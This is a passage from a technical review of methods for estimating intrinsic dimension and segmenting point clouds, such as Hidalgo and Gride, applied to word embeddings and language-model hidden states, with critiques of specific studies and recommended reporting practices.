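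The published values suggest that tight groups are rare. "Reap", with 2 meanings, scores 26.7, and "house", with 14, scores 29.0. The average link in the tree is about 1.09 for "reap" and 1.18 for "house", so the directions are widely spread around both words. A word with many meanings may well have more varied neighbors, which would explain the correlation. But its neighbors could also be more varied on a regular manifold, for instance if the local dimension is higher near that word.

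Jakubowski and colleagues offer a second piece of evidence. They grouped each word's neighbors into clusters and assigned each use of the word to the cluster that shared the most words with the surrounding text. Their best version, which used 5,000 neighbors (4 percent of the vocabulary), scored 0.0735 on the product of the competition's two measures, just behind the leading system's 0.0782. The result shows that a word's wider neighborhood contains information about its meanings, which is a weaker claim than that the word itself is a singular point.

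Whether the correlation holds in current language models is an open question. Repeating the test would require only an embedding table, a list of tokens that are whole words, and a count of each word's meanings. The new test should control for frequency and local dimension, and count well-separated groups of neighbors directly instead of adding up the bars.

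## Dividing a point cloud into parts of different dimension

Local homology identifies the points where parts of a space meet, while segmentation assigns each point to a part and each part a dimension. Some segmentation methods need only the distances between points, so they remain practical at dimensions where homology requires too much computation.

A single dimension estimate for a cloud that mixes parts of different dimension may not match any of the parts. Brown and colleagues used an image generator with 120 inputs to make 64,000 pictures of golden retrievers, then made 64,000 more with all but one input set to zero. The estimated dimension was 22 for the first set, 3 for the second and 5 for the two combined. Their estimator averages the reciprocals of the local dimensions, so the combined figure is close to the harmonic mean of 22 and 3, which is 5.3.

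### Why points can't label themselves

Grouping points by the dimension estimated around each one can mislabel many of them when each estimate uses only two neighbors. Suppose that half of the points lie on a sheet of dimension 2, half fill a region of dimension 8, and the only evidence about each point is the ratio $\mu$ of the distances to its second and first nearest neighbors. Under the assumptions of TwoNN, this ratio follows a Pareto distribution with density $d\mu^{-(d+1)}$. The densities for dimensions 2 and 8 are equal at $\mu=4^{1/6}$, or about 1.26, so the best rule assigns dimension 8 below that value and dimension 2 above it. This rule mislabels 37 percent of the points on the sheet and 16 percent of the points in the region.

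Using more neighbors per point reduces the noise. With 20 neighbors, the standard deviation is about 24 percent of the dimension, which is enough to tell dimension 2 from dimension 8 but not 4 from 5. But larger neighborhoods more often include points from another part or from a region of different density.

Pooling ratios from neighboring points avoids this trade-off. These points usually belong to the same part, so a method can combine their rough ratios into one estimate while still computing each ratio from a very small ball.

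### How Hidalgo pools neighbors

Allegra, Facco and colleagues (2020), in *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension*, turned this idea into a method called Hidalgo. It assumes that the points come from $K$ manifolds, where manifold $k$ has dimension $d_k$ and contributes a share $p_k$ of the points. The ratios then follow a mixture of Pareto distributions:

$$P(\mu_i)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,d_k\,\mu_i^{-(d_k+1)}.$$

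The mixture alone can't identify the parts because the distributions overlap too much. Hidalgo therefore adds a term that favors giving neighboring points the same label. If $n_i$ of the $q$ nearest neighbors of point $i$ share its label, the term is

$$\frac{\xi^{\,n_i}(1-\xi)^{q-n_i}}{\mathcal{Z}},$$

where $\xi$ is the assumed probability that a neighbor belongs to the same part, and $\mathcal{Z}$ is a normalizing factor that depends on the size of the part. The recommended settings are $q=3$ and $\xi=0.8$.

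Hidalgo fits the model by Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each label, dimension and share at random, given the current values of all the others. In their tests, Allegra and colleagues ran 100,000 rounds from each of ten random starts and kept the run with the highest posterior probability. They averaged over the last tenth of that run and accepted a point's label if its probability was above 0.8.

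### An example with dimensions 2 and 8

Suppose the sheet and the region have 500 points each, and one point has a ratio of 1.30. The Pareto density at 1.30 is 0.91 for dimension 2 and 0.75 for dimension 8. From this ratio alone, the odds of dimension 8 against dimension 2 are 0.83 to 1, which slightly favors the sheet.

If all three nearest neighbors currently have the label 8, the neighborhood term multiplies those odds by $(0.8/0.2)^3$, or 64. The odds become 53 to 1, which is a probability of 98 percent. If only two of the three have that label, the factor is 4 and the probability is 77 percent, which leaves the point unassigned. (The full calculation also includes other points that have this one among their own nearest neighbors.)

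Once the labels are drawn, each part's dimension follows from its ratios. If part $k$ has $N_k$ points and the logarithms of their ratios add up to $V_k$, the prior distribution that Allegra and colleagues use gives an average estimate of

$$\hat d_k=\frac{N_k+1}{V_k+1}.$$

The labels are random at the start, so both parts contain the same mixture of points and both estimates are about 3.2. The estimates move apart as neighboring points come to share labels. When every label is correct, $V_k$ is about 250 for the sheet and 62.5 for the region, and the estimates are 2.0 and 7.9.

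With the same numbers, the sampler can get stuck on a wrong label. Suppose a patch of the 8-dimensional region is wrongly labeled 2. A point's ratio can favor dimension 8 by at most 4 to 1, but three neighbors with the wrong label favor dimension 2 by 64 to 1. Each point in the patch therefore has at most a 6 percent chance of switching to the right label on its own. Raising $q$ or $\xi$ lowers this chance further. Hidalgo therefore needs several random starts.

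### Accuracy on data with known parts

Allegra and colleagues tested Hidalgo on artificial data with 1,000 points per part. Some of the parts overlap. The table gives normalized mutual information, which is 1 if the labels match the true parts perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. SMCE is a clustering method that links points likely to lie on the same manifold. The local estimate uses 50 neighbors and smooths the results.

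| True dimensions | Hidalgo's estimates | Hidalgo | SMCE | Local estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 4.7, 4.2 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 6, 4 | 5.8, 4.2 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 7, 4 | 6.9, 4.1 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 8, 4 | 7.6, 4.2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| 9, 4 | 9.0, 4.1 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 (flat) | 0.9, 1.9, 4.2, 4.6, 8.9 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 1, 2, 4, 5, 9 (curved) | 0.9, 2.2, 3.8, 5.2, 8.5 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.77 |

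Without the neighborhood term, Hidalgo scored below 0.001 on the sets with two parts, even when the parts had dimensions 9 and 4. With the term, Hidalgo did clearly better than the other two methods on the sets with five parts. SMCE did slightly better than Hidalgo on the sets with two parts, but it had the advantage of settings chosen to match the true labels.

Hidalgo's scores are probably somewhat optimistic as well. The supplement to the preprint, *Data segmentation based on the local intrinsic dimension* (2019), shows that the recommended $q$ and $\xi$ come from tests on these same kinds of artificial data. Other settings did much worse. With $q=2$, the score was about 0.4 or lower on every set tried, and with $q=10$ it was at most about 0.5 on every set except the one with two parts.

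The ratios are also not independent, because nearby points share neighbors. Restricting the analysis to points with no first or second neighbor in common removes this problem but leaves less than a fifth of the data. With this restriction, the score on the curved set fell from 0.84 to 0.61.

None of the artificial parts has more than 9 dimensions. In most of these tests, the estimate of the highest dimension was slightly too low, and the error should grow in higher dimensions, since Schulte and Rügamer found that TwoNN drastically underestimates them. The prior lowers the estimate further if the part is small. For a part with 500 points and a dimension of 389, it would reduce an otherwise perfect estimate to about 219.

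### How many parts

The user must set $K$, the number of parts, before running Hidalgo. Allegra and colleagues increase $K$ one step at a time until the average log-posterior stops improving. On both sets with five parts, the average log-posterior peaked at the correct number. *intRinsic* (Denti, 2021), a paper on a software package that includes Hidalgo, instead sets $K$ high, for example at 10, and uses a prior that tends to leave unnecessary parts empty.

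Hidalgo treats separate regions of equal dimension as separate parts, so there can be more parts than distinct dimensions. In 31,000 simulated configurations of a small protein, it found parts of dimension 11.8, 12.9, 13.2 and 22.7. Most of the folded configurations were in the 22.7-dimensional part, and the normalized mutual information between the parts and folding was 0.60. This is good evidence that the division is meaningful, because Hidalgo had no information about folding. In a brain scan, it found parts of dimension 16.2 and 31.9, and their normalized mutual information with involvement in the subject's task was lower, at 0.24. For company balance sheets, the normalized mutual information between the parts and credit quality was only 0.04.

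Allegra and colleagues warn that Hidalgo isn't suitable for discrete data or for data whose dimension changes continuously. Duplicate points also make the ratio undefined, because the distance between them is zero. An embedding table can contain duplicates, and a hub of short vectors would also distort the ratios, so an analysis of a vocabulary should remove both before the segmentation. The computation is feasible, since the brain data, with about 30,000 points, took roughly half an hour on one processor core.

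### Poisson mixtures and the choice of scale

An older approach models the number of points in a small ball of radius $r$. This number is on average proportional to the density times $r^d$. In *Stratification Learning*, Haro, Randall and Sapiro fitted a mixture of Poisson distributions to such counts, which gives each point a probability of belonging to each part. *Regularized Mixed Dimensionality and Density Learning in Computer Vision* added a constraint that favors spatial continuity, much like Hidalgo's neighborhood term. *Translated Poisson Mixture Model for Stratification Learning* (Haro, Randall and Sapiro, 2008) then extended the model to noisy data.

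These mixtures sort points by density as well as dimension, so a flat sheet with a dense half and a sparse half could produce two parts, both of dimension 2. That can be useful for describing data, but finding several parts is evidence against a single manifold only if their dimensions differ. Hidalgo is less sensitive to density because it uses only the ratio of each point's distances to its two nearest neighbors.

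The cost is that Hidalgo works at the smallest scale the data allow, where noise has the most influence. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, introduced an estimator called Gride that can work at larger scales. It typically uses the ratio of the distances to the $2k$-th and $k$-th neighbors. With the general formula given in *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026), the density of this ratio is

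$$f(\mu)=\frac{d\,(\mu^d-1)^{k-1}}{B(k,k)\,\mu^{(2k-1)d+1}},$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For $k=1$, this is the Pareto density again.

*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) illustrates that the distributions for different dimensions overlap less as $k$ grows. In the example with dimensions 2 and 8, using the first two neighbors mislabels 26 percent of the points on average. Using the 16th and 32nd neighbors would mislabel fewer than 1 percent, if the density is constant and the ball stays within one part out to the 32nd neighbor.

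Gride estimates one dimension for a whole cloud, so it doesn't divide the cloud into parts. Researchers mainly use it to choose a scale, by plotting the estimate against $k$ and looking for a plateau. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) did this by eye, and *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) did it for each model and training checkpoint. The best scale may differ between parts of a cloud, and Di Noia and colleagues describe a variant that chooses the scale separately for each point.

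A histogram of the ratios can also be an early sign that the data has parts of different dimension. Denti drew 1,500 points from a mixture of parts with dimensions 1, 3 and 5. The ratios of the second neighbor distance to the first looked like an ordinary Pareto distribution, but the ratios of the 20th to the 10th had several peaks.

### Images as a union of manifolds

Brown and colleagues' main experiment compared one image generator with a separate generator for each class. The separate generators had more parameters in total, so the experiment included a control that split the images at random into as many groups as there are classes. The scores below measure how much the generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

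| Images | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| Photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| Photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

The results for digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 fit the hypothesis well. For house numbers, the random groups did better than the classes, and the standard errors are as large as 15, so those results are not evidence of gaps. A second type of generator did give the expected order for house numbers.

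Brown and colleagues attribute the failure on CIFAR-100 to its having only 500 images per class. They also write that a single generator that also takes the class label as input beat the ordinary generator on this dataset, but its score in their table is 206.0, worse than the ordinary generator's 145.0. Better evidence comes from splitting the images into ten clusters without the labels, which gave 134.3.

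To check that the differences in dimension between classes weren't due to chance, Brown and colleagues repeated the estimates on eleven random samples of each class, usually with 1,000 images each. The estimates varied much less between samples than between classes, except for house numbers. But giving each class's generator its own dimension did not produce better images than giving them all the same one. Separate dimensions did help with the artificial golden retrievers, whose two dimensions are much further apart.

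A better score for separate generators doesn't prove that there are gaps between classes, because two classes joined by a thin bridge of rare images might also be easier to model separately. Brown and colleagues call disconnection the simplest explanation but accept that some classes, such as ones and sevens, may overlap. They also note that their hypothesis doesn't cover cases where the dimension varies within one connected piece, which matter most for stratified spaces.

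### Strata in language model hidden states

Li and Sarwate, in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*, looked for strata in the last hidden layer of language models. They ran five models on 500 texts from each of six sources: three collections of movie reviews, one of Amazon reviews, one of tweets and one of news articles. They reported dimensions for three of the models.

Li and Sarwate used a mixture of experts, in which several small models jointly reconstruct each vector. Each of the seven experts has a dictionary of 32 learned directions and can combine only a fixed number of them, from 8 for the simplest expert to 32 for the most complex. A gating network sets each expert's weight for a given vector. Li and Sarwate fixed the number of strata at five in advance and measured the dimension of each stratum as the number of principal components needed to capture 75 percent of its variance. Their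 second measure of complexity was the average number of directions that the experts used.

| Stratum | RoBERTa: dimension (directions) | Llama-3.2-1B: dimension (directions) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B: dimension (directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 (20.7) | 2 (18.4) | 4 (21.0) |
| 1 | 11 (20.2) | 16 (18.6) | 9 (17.0) |
| 2 | 10 (19.7) | 4 (11.7) | 3 (21.3) |
| 3 | 13 (20.5) | 16 (19.1) | 12 (20.4) |
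| 4 | 5 (19.5) | 13 (17.1) | 8 (22.9) |

Li and Sarwate conclude that the hidden states form strata of different dimensions rather than one smooth manifold. Their results don't support that conclusion, because counting principal components measures how variance is distributed, not how many dimensions a set has. Suppose two clusters both fill 20 dimensions. If the first varies equally in every direction, it needs 15 components to explain 75 percent of its variance. If two directions hold 80 percent of the second cluster's variance, it needs at most 2. The method would report very different dimensions for the two clusters. The count can also be too high for a curved set. A circle, for example, has dimension 1 but needs 2 components.

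The two measures of complexity don't always rank the strata in the same order either. In the DeepSeek model, the stratum with the lowest dimension, 3, uses more directions on average than the one with the highest, 12. In RoBERTa the rankings match, but the average number of directions varies only from 19.5 to 20.7.

It is also unclear whether the strata reflect anything beyond the source of the text. Li and Sarwate observe that texts from similar sources tend to share a stratum, especially in the two larger models. But the sources differ in length and style as well as topic, and any clustering method might separate long news articles from tweets. Li and Sarwate propose that the dimension depends on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, but they don't report perplexities. Allegra and colleagues point out that in most standard clustering benchmarks, the clusters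 don't differ significantly in dimension and are dense regions of one manifold.

Running the method on artificial vectors from a single distribution would show how much five forced strata differ when the data has only one. It would also make the experiment more informative to look for strata within one source, among texts of similar length, and compare them with a property that the method didn't use, as Allegra and colleagues did with protein folding.

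### Checking a segmentation

A segmentation should not depend on its random starting point. Reporting only the best of ten runs hides any such dependence, but computing the normalized mutual information between the labels from different runs can reveal it. If several runs have nearly the same posterior probability but very different labels, the data don't determine the parts.

The parts should also persist at other scales. With Hidalgo, the simplest way to change the scale is to keep a random half of the points, then a quarter, which moves every point's nearest neighbors farther away. The labels of the remaining points and the dimensions of the parts should stay mostly the same. With an embedding table, this check works only after removing the short vectors, because thinning the table makes a hub more influential.

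Even a method based on ratios needs a separate control for uneven density. Noise raises the estimated dimension most where points are close together, as in the noisy plane that Facco and colleagues tested. A single noisy sheet with a dense half and a sparse half could therefore appear to have two parts of different dimension. To test for this, an analyst can generate a cloud that has one dimension throughout but matches the real data's noise and range of distances between neighbors. If the same procedure divides this cloud into parts whose dimensions differ as much as those in the real data, density and noise are enough to explain the result.

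Parts that pass these tests may touch, as in a stratified space, or be separate, as in a union of manifolds. Hidalgo's labels can't settle which, because its model allows both, but the distances between points can help. Suppose neighboring points within each part are typically 0.1 apart. If the closest points from different parts are 0.5 apart, there is probably a gap. If they are also about 0.1 apart, the parts may touch, but a gap narrower than 0.1 would look the same.

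GPT-2's numeric tokens would be a good test case because their estimated dimensions are low. After removing the short vectors, an analyst could check whether Hidalgo puts the numeric tokens in a separate part, then measure the distance from that part to the rest of the embedding table. If the two appear to touch, the analyst could use local homology to examine the tokens near the contact, provided the dimension there is low enough.

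## Reading intrinsic dimension in hidden states

When the point cloud consists of hidden states, a result can reverse depending on the texts, the positions recorded and how many times each word occurs. The analyst chooses all three, often without noticing the last.

Two studies that used different point clouds found opposite effects of shuffling text on estimated intrinsic dimension. In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Emily Cheng and colleagues estimated the dimension of 10,000 hidden states at a time, each from the last position of a different 20-word sequence. Shuffled text gave lower estimates than ordinary text in the middle layers. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) used the hidden states of all 1,024 tokens in one prompt as the point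 cloud and averaged the estimates over 2,244 prompts. Shuffling raised these estimates. Both studies used Gride and shuffled text in ways that preserved word frequencies, and four models in one study matched models in the other in family and size.

Viswanathan and colleagues point out that the tokens of a coherent prompt share a subject, which keeps their intrinsic dimension low. Shuffling the tokens destroys this connection, so the dimension within the prompt rises. This doesn't explain why shuffling lowers the dimension across prompts, which is measured on last-position states from thousands of unrelated texts that have little in common even before shuffling. Cheng and colleagues attribute this fall to the lack of linguistic structure for the model to process.

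### The usual profile across layers

Most studies report one estimate of intrinsic dimension per layer and plot it against depth. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues did this for transformers trained on proteins and images in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023). They averaged the hidden states over all positions of each input, then applied TwoNN. In three protein models, the estimate rose to a peak of 20 to 32 in the first third of the layers, fell to a plateau of 5 to 7, and rose again at the end. In three image models, it peaked at 25 to 32. In the two larger image models, it then fell to about 22 and rose to a second, shallower peak.

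Their evidence on language was preliminary, but Cheng and colleagues later found that intrinsic dimension peaked in the early or middle layers of five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In four of them, the peak began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT, it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models had no such peak.

The two groups disagree about how to interpret the peak. Valeriani and colleagues found that information about image classes and distant relationships between proteins was most accessible in the layers after the peak, where intrinsic dimension is low. Cheng and colleagues argue that language models first process meaning in the peak layers themselves. A plot of dimension against depth doesn't show what the hidden states contain, so both groups tested that separately.

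### What one figure does to mixed data

TwoNN averages the logarithms of the neighbor distance ratios, which gives about $1/d$ at dimension $d$, and inverts the result. If half the points lie in a part of dimension 5 and half in a part of dimension 50, the estimate is

$$\hat d=\left[\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac15+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{50}\right]^{-1}=\frac{1}{0.11}\approx 9.1.$$

The estimate is 9, although no point in the cloud has a neighborhood of that dimension. It is much closer to 5 because averaging reciprocals gives low dimensions more influence. Some studies instead estimate a dimension around each point and take the ordinary mean, which gives 27.5 for the same cloud.

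| Points at dimension 5 | Points at dimension 50 | TwoNN on the whole cloud | Mean of the local dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 9.1 | 27.5 |
| 25% | 75% | 15.4 | 38.8 |
| 10% | 90% | 26.3 | 45.5 |

(The table assumes that every estimate is accurate and that each point's nearest neighbors belong to its own part. In practice, estimates for the part of dimension 50 would be too low.)

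The estimate could therefore rise from 9 to 15 between two layers because half of the points in the low-dimensional part moved to the higher-dimensional one, even if neither part gained dimensions. A change of corpus can have the same effect if the new texts produce a larger share of points in the higher-dimensional part. A single curve cannot distinguish these cases, but a segmentation method such as Hidalgo could help.

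### How repeated words change the estimate

The dimension measured for a part of speech can depend on how many different words the sample includes. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, compared 10,000 occurrences each of nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension in nearly every layer, but they included more than 2,600 different words and the prepositions only about 43. When the comparison used 25 words of each kind, with 400 occurrences per word, prepositions had the higher dimension.

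To find out why, Osman and colleagues built eleven sets of 10,000 hidden states from Wikipedia text. Each state came from the final word of a passage, always a noun. One set used a single noun 10,000 times, another used 10,000 nouns once each, and the rest fell in between. The text before the noun differed every time.

Their explanation relies on hidden states of the same word forming a cluster. Suppose a set has $N$ states and $n$ different nouns, so that each noun occurs $m=N/n$ times. Gride at scale $k$ compares the distances to a point's $k$-th and $(k/2)$-th neighbors. A point has only $m-1$ neighbors with the same noun, so the $k$-th neighbor must be a different noun once $k$ reaches $m$. This happens at

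$$n=\frac{N}{k}.$$

With 100 nouns and 100 occurrences of each, a point's 32nd and 64th neighbors can both be occurrences of the same noun, so at scale 64 Gride measures how that noun's hidden state varies with context. The 128th and 256th neighbors must both be other nouns, so at scale 256 Gride measures how different nouns are arranged. At scale 128, the 64th neighbor can be inside the noun's cluster while the 128th is outside it, so the estimate mixes the two quantities.

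The formula, which has no fitted parameters, correctly predicted where the change occurred at all six scales from 16 to 512 and in all eight models. The change also appeared with the Levina–Bickel estimator and with a mixture of nouns, verbs, adjectives and other words. Osman and colleagues checked the assumption about clusters directly. In early and middle layers, nearly all of a state's $m-1$ nearest neighbors were occurrences of the same noun. In the last layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance.

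Sets with fewer nouns gave higher estimates below the transition and lower estimates above it. Osman and colleagues conjecture that more occurrences of a noun reveal more directions in which context can move it. The edge of the cluster formed by a noun's occurrences could produce the same pattern. If a noun has 100 occurrences, a ball around one of them that contains 64 others extends into the sparse outskirts of the cluster. The number of points in the ball grows slowly there, which lowers the estimate. If the noun has 10,000 occurrences, the nearest 64 are all close by.

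Ordinary text mixes the two cases. "The" makes up roughly one word in twenty in English, so 10,000 random positions include about 500 occurrences of it, along with many words that occur once. At scale 64, the neighbors of "the" can all be other occurrences of "the", while the neighbors of a word that occurs once are all different words. A single dimension estimate for the sample averages over both cases.

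The shape of the layer profile is more robust than its height. Osman and colleagues found the middle peak on both sides of the transition. Near the transition, they also found a second, sharper peak in the last layers, which they attribute to the clusters loosening there. A late peak in another study could therefore come from its word sampling.

### Whether the estimates follow the true dimension

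Schulte and Rügamer make a more general objection, which concerns how dimension can change from one layer to the next. They define the dimension at a point $x$ by how quickly the probability $\mu$ inside a ball $B(x,r)$ falls as the ball shrinks:

$$d_\mu(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

A map is Lipschitz if it never stretches a distance by more than some fixed factor $L$. Such a map sends everything within $r$ of $x$ to within $Lr$ of the image of $x$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around the image holds at least as much probability as the original ball. As the radius shrinks, the probability around the image therefore can't fall faster than it did around $x$, so the dimension can stay the same or drop but can't rise.

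Nearly all standard network components are Lipschitz, though the usual form of attention is Lipschitz only when its inputs are bounded. Yet estimates of intrinsic dimension rise in the early layers of image networks, and Schulte and Rügamer found the same rise in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that common estimators don't track the true dimension, even allowing for a constant bias. Separating the images by class didn't remove the rise, so a union of manifolds doesn't explain it.

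The argument works for convolutional image networks, where the measured cloud contains the whole output of each layer. It has a gap for language models, because Schulte and Rügamer measured only the last position and attention also brings in the others. Suppose all the prompts have the same length and end in the same word. Their last-position states start as a single point and spread out once attention adds the earlier text. If the inputs were continuous, the dimension at the last position could truly rise from layer to layer, as long as it stayed within the dimension of the whole input. (Since real prompts are discrete, the true dimension is zero in every layer, and no positive estimate can match it.)

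The theorem also concerns the limit as the radius goes to zero, while an estimator works at the distance between neighbors. Suppose a strip is 1 long and 0.001 wide, with sampled points about 0.01 apart. An estimator gives a dimension of about 1. If a layer makes the strip 1,000 times wider and the points remain dense enough, the estimate becomes 2. The strip is two-dimensional both before and after, so the first estimate is wrong, but the increase reflects a real change in the strip's shape at that scale. Schulte and Rügamer's result rules out reading a profile as the limiting dimension, but a profile may still support a claim about dimension over a stated range of distances.

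Their alternative explanation is based on how distances changed in the early layers of the three language models, where the distances to near and far neighbors grew by similar amounts. If the first two neighbors lie at distances of 1.00 and 1.10, the estimated dimension is 10.5. Adding 1 to both distances brings their ratio closer to one and raises the estimate to 20.5.

Schulte and Rügamer then looked for why the states move apart. The number of coordinates was 4,096 in every layer, so it couldn't be the cause. The average cosine similarity between states hardly changed across most layers. The lengths of the states did grow, in a pattern close to that of the neighbor distances. But growth alone can't change the estimated intrinsic dimension, because doubling every vector doubles every distance and leaves the ratios between distances unchanged. The states must also spread into more directions,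 or their lengths must change unevenly.

They measured this spread with von Neumann entropy. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the entropy is

$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i.$$

The entropy $S$ is 2.30 when variance is spread equally over ten directions, but only 0.54 when one direction has 90 percent of it and the other nine share the rest equally. Across the layers of all three language models, entropy rose and fell much like the estimated dimension, and the two were similarly related in image networks. Unlike dimension, entropy can increase under a Lipschitz map.

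This makes the spread of variance a plausible explanation for the profiles. But the evidence is that two curves have similar shapes, and Schulte and Rügamer didn't vary the spread to test whether the estimate changed too. Variance can also be spread across many directions when the intrinsic dimension is low, since a curved line has dimension 1 even if it bends through many directions.

### Local dimensions during training

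*Less is More* (2025) makes one estimate per token instead of a single estimate. Its standard procedure for text takes the hidden states from 7,000 passages, removes duplicates, and draws 60,000 of the rest at random. It then applies TwoNN to the 128 nearest neighbors of each state. Most of the experiments use the last layer of RoBERTa or BERT, two older models that process text in both directions, and some use GPT-2-medium.

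On a collection of dialogues, the middle half of RoBERTa's local dimension estimates ran from about 5.5 to 8. If the 128 ratios in a neighborhood were independent, sampling error alone would give the middle half a width of about 0.8 around a dimension of 7. Shared neighbors make the error larger, but probably not three times as large, so the dimension or the density seems to vary from token to token. The paper also interprets the wider spread in smaller neighborhoods as a sign of varied structure, but that argument is weaker because smaller neighborhoods give noisier estimates anyway.

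The paper's main interest is in how the mean of these local dimensions changes. After further training of RoBERTa on the dialogues, the mean fell by 1.19 standard deviations on unseen dialogues from the same collection, but by only about 0.1 on Reddit comments and Wikipedia. Three experiments then compared the mean with performance during training:

- A tiny transformer learned to add numbers modulo 197. It soon memorized its training examples and, in some runs, began to solve new ones much later, a phenomenon called grokking. In those runs, the mean local dimension on the training examples first rose and then dropped. With only 10 or 15 percent of all sums as training examples, the model never generalized and the mean stayed high.
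- A RoBERTa-based model learned to keep track of what a user wants in a dialogue. Its loss on held-out data was lowest after 7,500 batches, but its accuracy kept improving. The mean local dimension also kept falling, and leveled off at about 25,000 batches, when accuracy did.
- A BERT-based model learned to recognize emotions. The mean fell from 9.94 to 7.25 in the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose to about 8 while the loss on held-out data climbed steeply.

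In all three cases, the mean on the training data gave information that would normally require held-out examples. Calling this prediction is a little generous, since the drop before grokking coincided with the rise in held-out accuracy instead of preceding it. The emotion experiment is also less clear, because average performance across the emotions, counting rare ones equally, kept improving for about three epochs while the rising dimension suggested overfitting.

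A lower dimension isn't always better. Cheng and colleagues found that the dimension of Pythia's last-position states rose during pretraining. The two findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different point clouds and different kinds of training, but together they show that no general rule holds. *Less is More* recommends comparing a model's dimension only with its own starting value, because the absolute values depend on the architecture and settings.

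### A game-playing agent, and the search for singular points

*Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* provides a comparison outside language. Justin Curry and colleagues trained a small transformer to collect two coins while avoiding moving spotlights. Each image of the game became one point, giving about 4,500 points from 250 games. The team estimated the local dimension in the first transformer block from the slope of the volume-growth curve between the 50th and 90th neighbors.

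The local dimensions ranged from about 6 to 21. Curry and colleagues divide them into four clusters, the lowest at 6 to 8 and the highest at 14 to 21. They criticize studies that average over such differences. The dimension tended to be low for images from early in the game or with few spotlights, and high for crowded images. In the two games they discuss in detail, it rose sharply around the time the agent collected a coin.

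The broad pattern is plausible, since an image with more moving objects can vary in more ways. The borders between the clusters are less certain. A slope over those neighbors has a sampling error of about 16 percent, or 1.3 at dimension 8, even when the points are independent, and successive images from one game are not. The range of estimates also depends on the scale. When Curry and colleagues fixed the range of distances instead of the range of neighbors, the highest estimates were about 45.

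They also plotted eight curves, four of which flatten and then steepen, which is evidence against a fiber bundle. The evidence is weak because they judged these changes by eye, without p-values, but this is one of the few direct attempts to find singular points inside a network. Most work on hidden states only estimates dimension.

The same test on a language model would have to account for repeated words. If each word occurs 100 times in a tight cluster, the curve around one occurrence rises to about 100 points, flattens in the gap around the cluster, and steepens when other words come into range. A slope-change test could then reject both of its null hypotheses, even though separate clusters of equal dimension form a manifold. Using each word only once would remove this problem. Unlike with an embedding table, an analyst can also collect more hidden states around a suspected singular point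 and check whether the irregularity persists at smaller distances.

### Whether a summary can be useful without being a dimension

An estimate of intrinsic dimension can help predict something about a model even if it doesn't measure the dimension of any manifold. Viswanathan and colleagues found that prompts with a higher estimated dimension also had a higher average surprisal, meaning that the model gave lower probabilities to the tokens that came next. The correlation was positive from the early layers onward in all four models.

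They then used the estimates from every layer of Llama 3 8B to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones. A linear classifier was right 90 to 94 percent of the time on three collections, compared with 52 to 80 percent for two existing safety filters. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on examples from the same collections. In one collection, the harmless texts came from a different source than the malicious ones, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the source.

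The entropy of the predictions that can be read from each layer was a more informative alternative to dimension. It did better than dimension on two of the collections, with 96 and 98 percent, but reached only 65 percent on the third, where dimension reached 92. On shorter prompts from that third collection, entropy did better, with 88 to 98 percent compared with 59 to 68 percent for dimension. The estimated dimension clearly contains usable information, but it isn't yet known when it adds anything to a simpler measure.

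Valeriani and colleagues used intrinsic dimension for a different purpose, to choose which layers to use when searching for related proteins. They chose layers from the plateau after the peak, which improved on an existing method based on the last layer by about 6 percent. Their approach depends on whether the low point of the curve keeps identifying good layers in new models, which anyone can check, and not on whether the plateau's true dimension is 6.

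The evidence needed therefore depends on the claim. A warning signal needs tests on new data and a comparison with statistics that are easier to compute, such as entropy or vector length. A claim that hidden states form strata needs accurate local dimensions and evidence that the parts meet, and success as a warning signal provides neither.

### What a report should give

Five pieces of information would make most of these results easier to interpret and compare:

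- The sampling rule, including the corpus, the positions, the number of points, and how often each word occurs. A comparison between groups should match them on the number of different words and on occurrences per word.
- The scale, as a number of neighbors and a typical distance, with results at several scales. For hidden states, the share of neighbors that belong to the same word shows whether the estimate describes one word's contexts or the arrangement of different words.
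- The distribution of local dimensions as well as the mean, and which kind of mean it is. The spread that sampling error alone would produce belongs beside it.
- A shuffled control that uses the same sampling rule. It keeps the word frequencies and changes the order, so it shows how much of the estimate depends on coherent text.
- A normalized variant, with every hidden state divided by its length. Uneven lengths can distort distances here as short vectors do in an embedding table. The report should also say whether the last layer includes the model's final normalization step, which changed the lengths so drastically that Schulte and Rügamer left that layer out of most of their plots.

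## Judging whether singular tokens make model output unstable

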